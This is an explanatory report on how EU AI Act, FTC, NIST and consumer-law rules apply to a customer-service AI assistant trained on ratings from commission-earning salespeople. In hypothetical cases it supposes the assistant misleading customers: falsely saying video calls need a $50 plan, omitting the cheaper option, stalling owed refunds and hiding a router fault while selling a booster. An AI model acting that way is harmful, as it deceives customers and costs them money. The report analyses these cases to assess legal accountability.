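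The duty to look for bias covers only bias that is likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. An assistant that talks customers of every background into spending an extra $240 a year probably does none of these. The duty would be more relevant if the assistant upsold more often to customers of one ethnic group.

#### Which assistants it covers

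Most customer service assistants aren't high-risk under the EU AI Act. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be part of a product, such as a toy or medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Or it may have a use that the Act lists in one of eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, essential services and critical infrastructure.

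For critical infrastructure, which may well include broadband networks, the Act covers only AI systems that serve as safety components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system intended only for user assistance or service efficiency isn't a safety component. An assistant that recommends plans and handles refunds therefore falls outside Article 10.

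Banks and insurers have to be more careful. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance among the high-risk uses. Another law firm, William Fry, notes that under the guidelines a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. If a bank's assistant answers everyday questions and also assesses creditworthiness, Article 10 could therefore apply to the ratings behind both functions. The same rule could apply to the broadband company if its assistant started checking customers' credit before letting them pay for a router in instalments.

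#### When it applies

Nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union says it delayed the article because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

Systems already on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. In 2027, a bank could therefore launch an assistant trained on its sales team's ratings and keep using it. It is unclear whether retraining the assistant on new ratings would count as a significant change.

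### Who counts as independent

Under the FTC's rule on consumer reviews, which took effect in October 2024, officers and managers who review their own company's products must clearly disclose their connection to the company. The rule also bars businesses from offering payment for reviews on condition that they are positive. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for companies that appear to have broken the rule, puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

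The rule probably doesn't cover private training ratings, although a salesperson who rates answers about the $50 plan resembles a manager who posts a five-star review. In both cases, someone with a hidden stake supplies a judgment that other people rely on. As of December 2025, the rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation that a real or supposed consumer submits and that appears on a website or platform for such evaluations. A staff rater doesn't pose as a customer, and the rating goes into a training set that no shopper sees. The rating isn't a testimonial either, because a testimonial is an advertising message.

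Even if the company published the ratings, the rule's ban on false reviews would not cover a salesperson's preference between two answers, because that preference is an opinion. FTC staff explain that the ban covers what happened when someone used a product, not whether the reviewer sincerely liked it.

The FTC staff's advice on star ratings is more useful as an analogy. A company may ask insiders to review its products if they disclose their connection, but it could still violate the FTC Act if those reviews materially raise a product's average rating, because shoppers may look only at the stars and miss the disclosures. A reward model's score likewise doesn't show whose choices produced it.

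The company would face a greater legal risk if it advertised its raters as independent. Suppose it set up a "Home Internet Advice Institute" whose staff compared broadband assistants and ranked the company's own first. The rule forbids a business to falsely present an organisation it controls as a source of independent opinions about a category that includes its own products. FTC staff give the example of a company that invents a seal of approval and awards it to itself. An advertisement saying "independent experts chose these answers" could also be deceptive under Section 5 if the experts were salespeople.

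#### Assessors who didn't build the system

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors, internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system, or both. It also recommends consulting users, outside experts and affected communities when the organisation's risk tolerance requires it.

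Under NIST's advice, an assistant's developers, who may have spent months improving it, shouldn't be the only people to assess it. This addresses one conflict of interest in staff ratings, but a company could follow the wording and still have its sales team do the assessment, because salespeople didn't build the assistant. The advice is also about people who evaluate a system, and barely covers those whose ratings train it.

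#### The AI companies' outside auditors

In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

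On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December to "monitor model safety" and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

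The accord covers companies that develop AI models or make chips for them, not the many businesses that tune those models for their own customers. An auditor at OpenAI might check how the company trains its models and never see the broadband company's version. Even inside the six companies, the terms of the auditors' work will determine whether they look at raters, and "model safety" doesn't obviously include a tendency to recommend expensive plans.

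The six companies will also hire their own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before Duflo and colleagues' experiment. The AI companies' auditors may have stronger reputations to protect, but the accord would be more convincing if someone else chose and paid them.

### When the sales team rated the assistant

Suppose the broadband company sells in the United States, the UK and the EU, and its salespeople supplied every rating of the assistant's answers about plans, refunds and faults. The law would treat some of those answers very differently from others, even if the same bias in the ratings had influenced them all.

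| The assistant's answer | Likely position under consumer law |
|---|---|
| It tells the couple that video calls require the $50 plan | Misleading in all three places, because the claim is false and affects what they buy |
| It truthfully calls the $50 plan a great choice for working from home but leaves out that the $30 plan would be enough | Uncertain; the strongest argument is that the couple asked what they needed and didn't get the information to decide |
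| It tells a customer to wait for the next statement when the company owes $50 | The company owes the money under its own terms, and delaying tactics could also break consumer law |
| It recommends a $90 booster and doesn't mention the router's confirmed fault | Probably misleading in all three places, because the customer would want to know about the fault before buying |

In each case, a regulator would probably start with the assistant's conversations rather than the ratings. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents and written answers. The agency could ask for transcripts, the system prompt, test results and complaints. If it suspected that training caused the bias, it could also ask for the preference pairs, the rating instructions and the sales team's bonus scheme. In the EU, the directive on unfair practices lets courts and regulators require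 a company to produce evidence for its factual claims, such as the claim about video calls.

The company's own checks could also become evidence. If an internal audit found that salespeople favoured the $50 plan far more often than their salaried colleagues did, and the company launched the assistant anyway, it would struggle to claim that it hadn't known about the bias. That risk may tempt some companies not to check. But under UK guidance, a business should monitor its assistant, so a lack of records would be a poor defence there. The safest course is to look for bias, fix it and keep a record of both.

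A regulator could demand more if the assistant were high-risk. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the documentation for such systems must include the data's origin and the procedures for labelling and cleaning it. From December 2027, a regulator could therefore ask a bank how it collected the ratings behind an assistant that assesses creditworthiness. The EU's AI Office can also request information about the systems it supervises and inspect a company's premises. Such an inquiry would probably reveal the salespeople's role, but their involvement wouldn't in itself break Article 10.

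None of these rules requires the broadband company to record who rated its assistant, stop salespeople from rating answers about its plans, or disclose to customers whose preferences shaped the answers. A company could follow all of them and still train its assistant entirely on the choices of people who earn commission.

Consumer law also works poorly against a bias that appears only across many conversations. Suppose the assistant recommends the $50 plan to 25% of households that don't need it, without saying anything false, while an assistant trained on independent ratings would recommend it to 14%. No single conversation could prove the bias, because an unbiased assistant sometimes makes the same mistake. A regulator would need thousands of conversations and a fair standard for what each household needed. In the United States, it could argue that the practice is unfair, since small losses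 to many customers can add up to a substantial injury. It would also have to show that customers couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss, and the company would reply that its website listed the $30 plan.

Lawmakers could regulate staff incentives directly, as they have in finance. MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on investment services, forbids firms to set pay or sales targets that encourage staff to recommend one product to an ordinary client when another would suit that client better. The directive covers only investment services and was written with client-facing staff in mind. A similar rule for AI assistants would also have to name the people who rate the answers, because a salesperson who rates them can influence thousands of recommendations without speaking to a customer.
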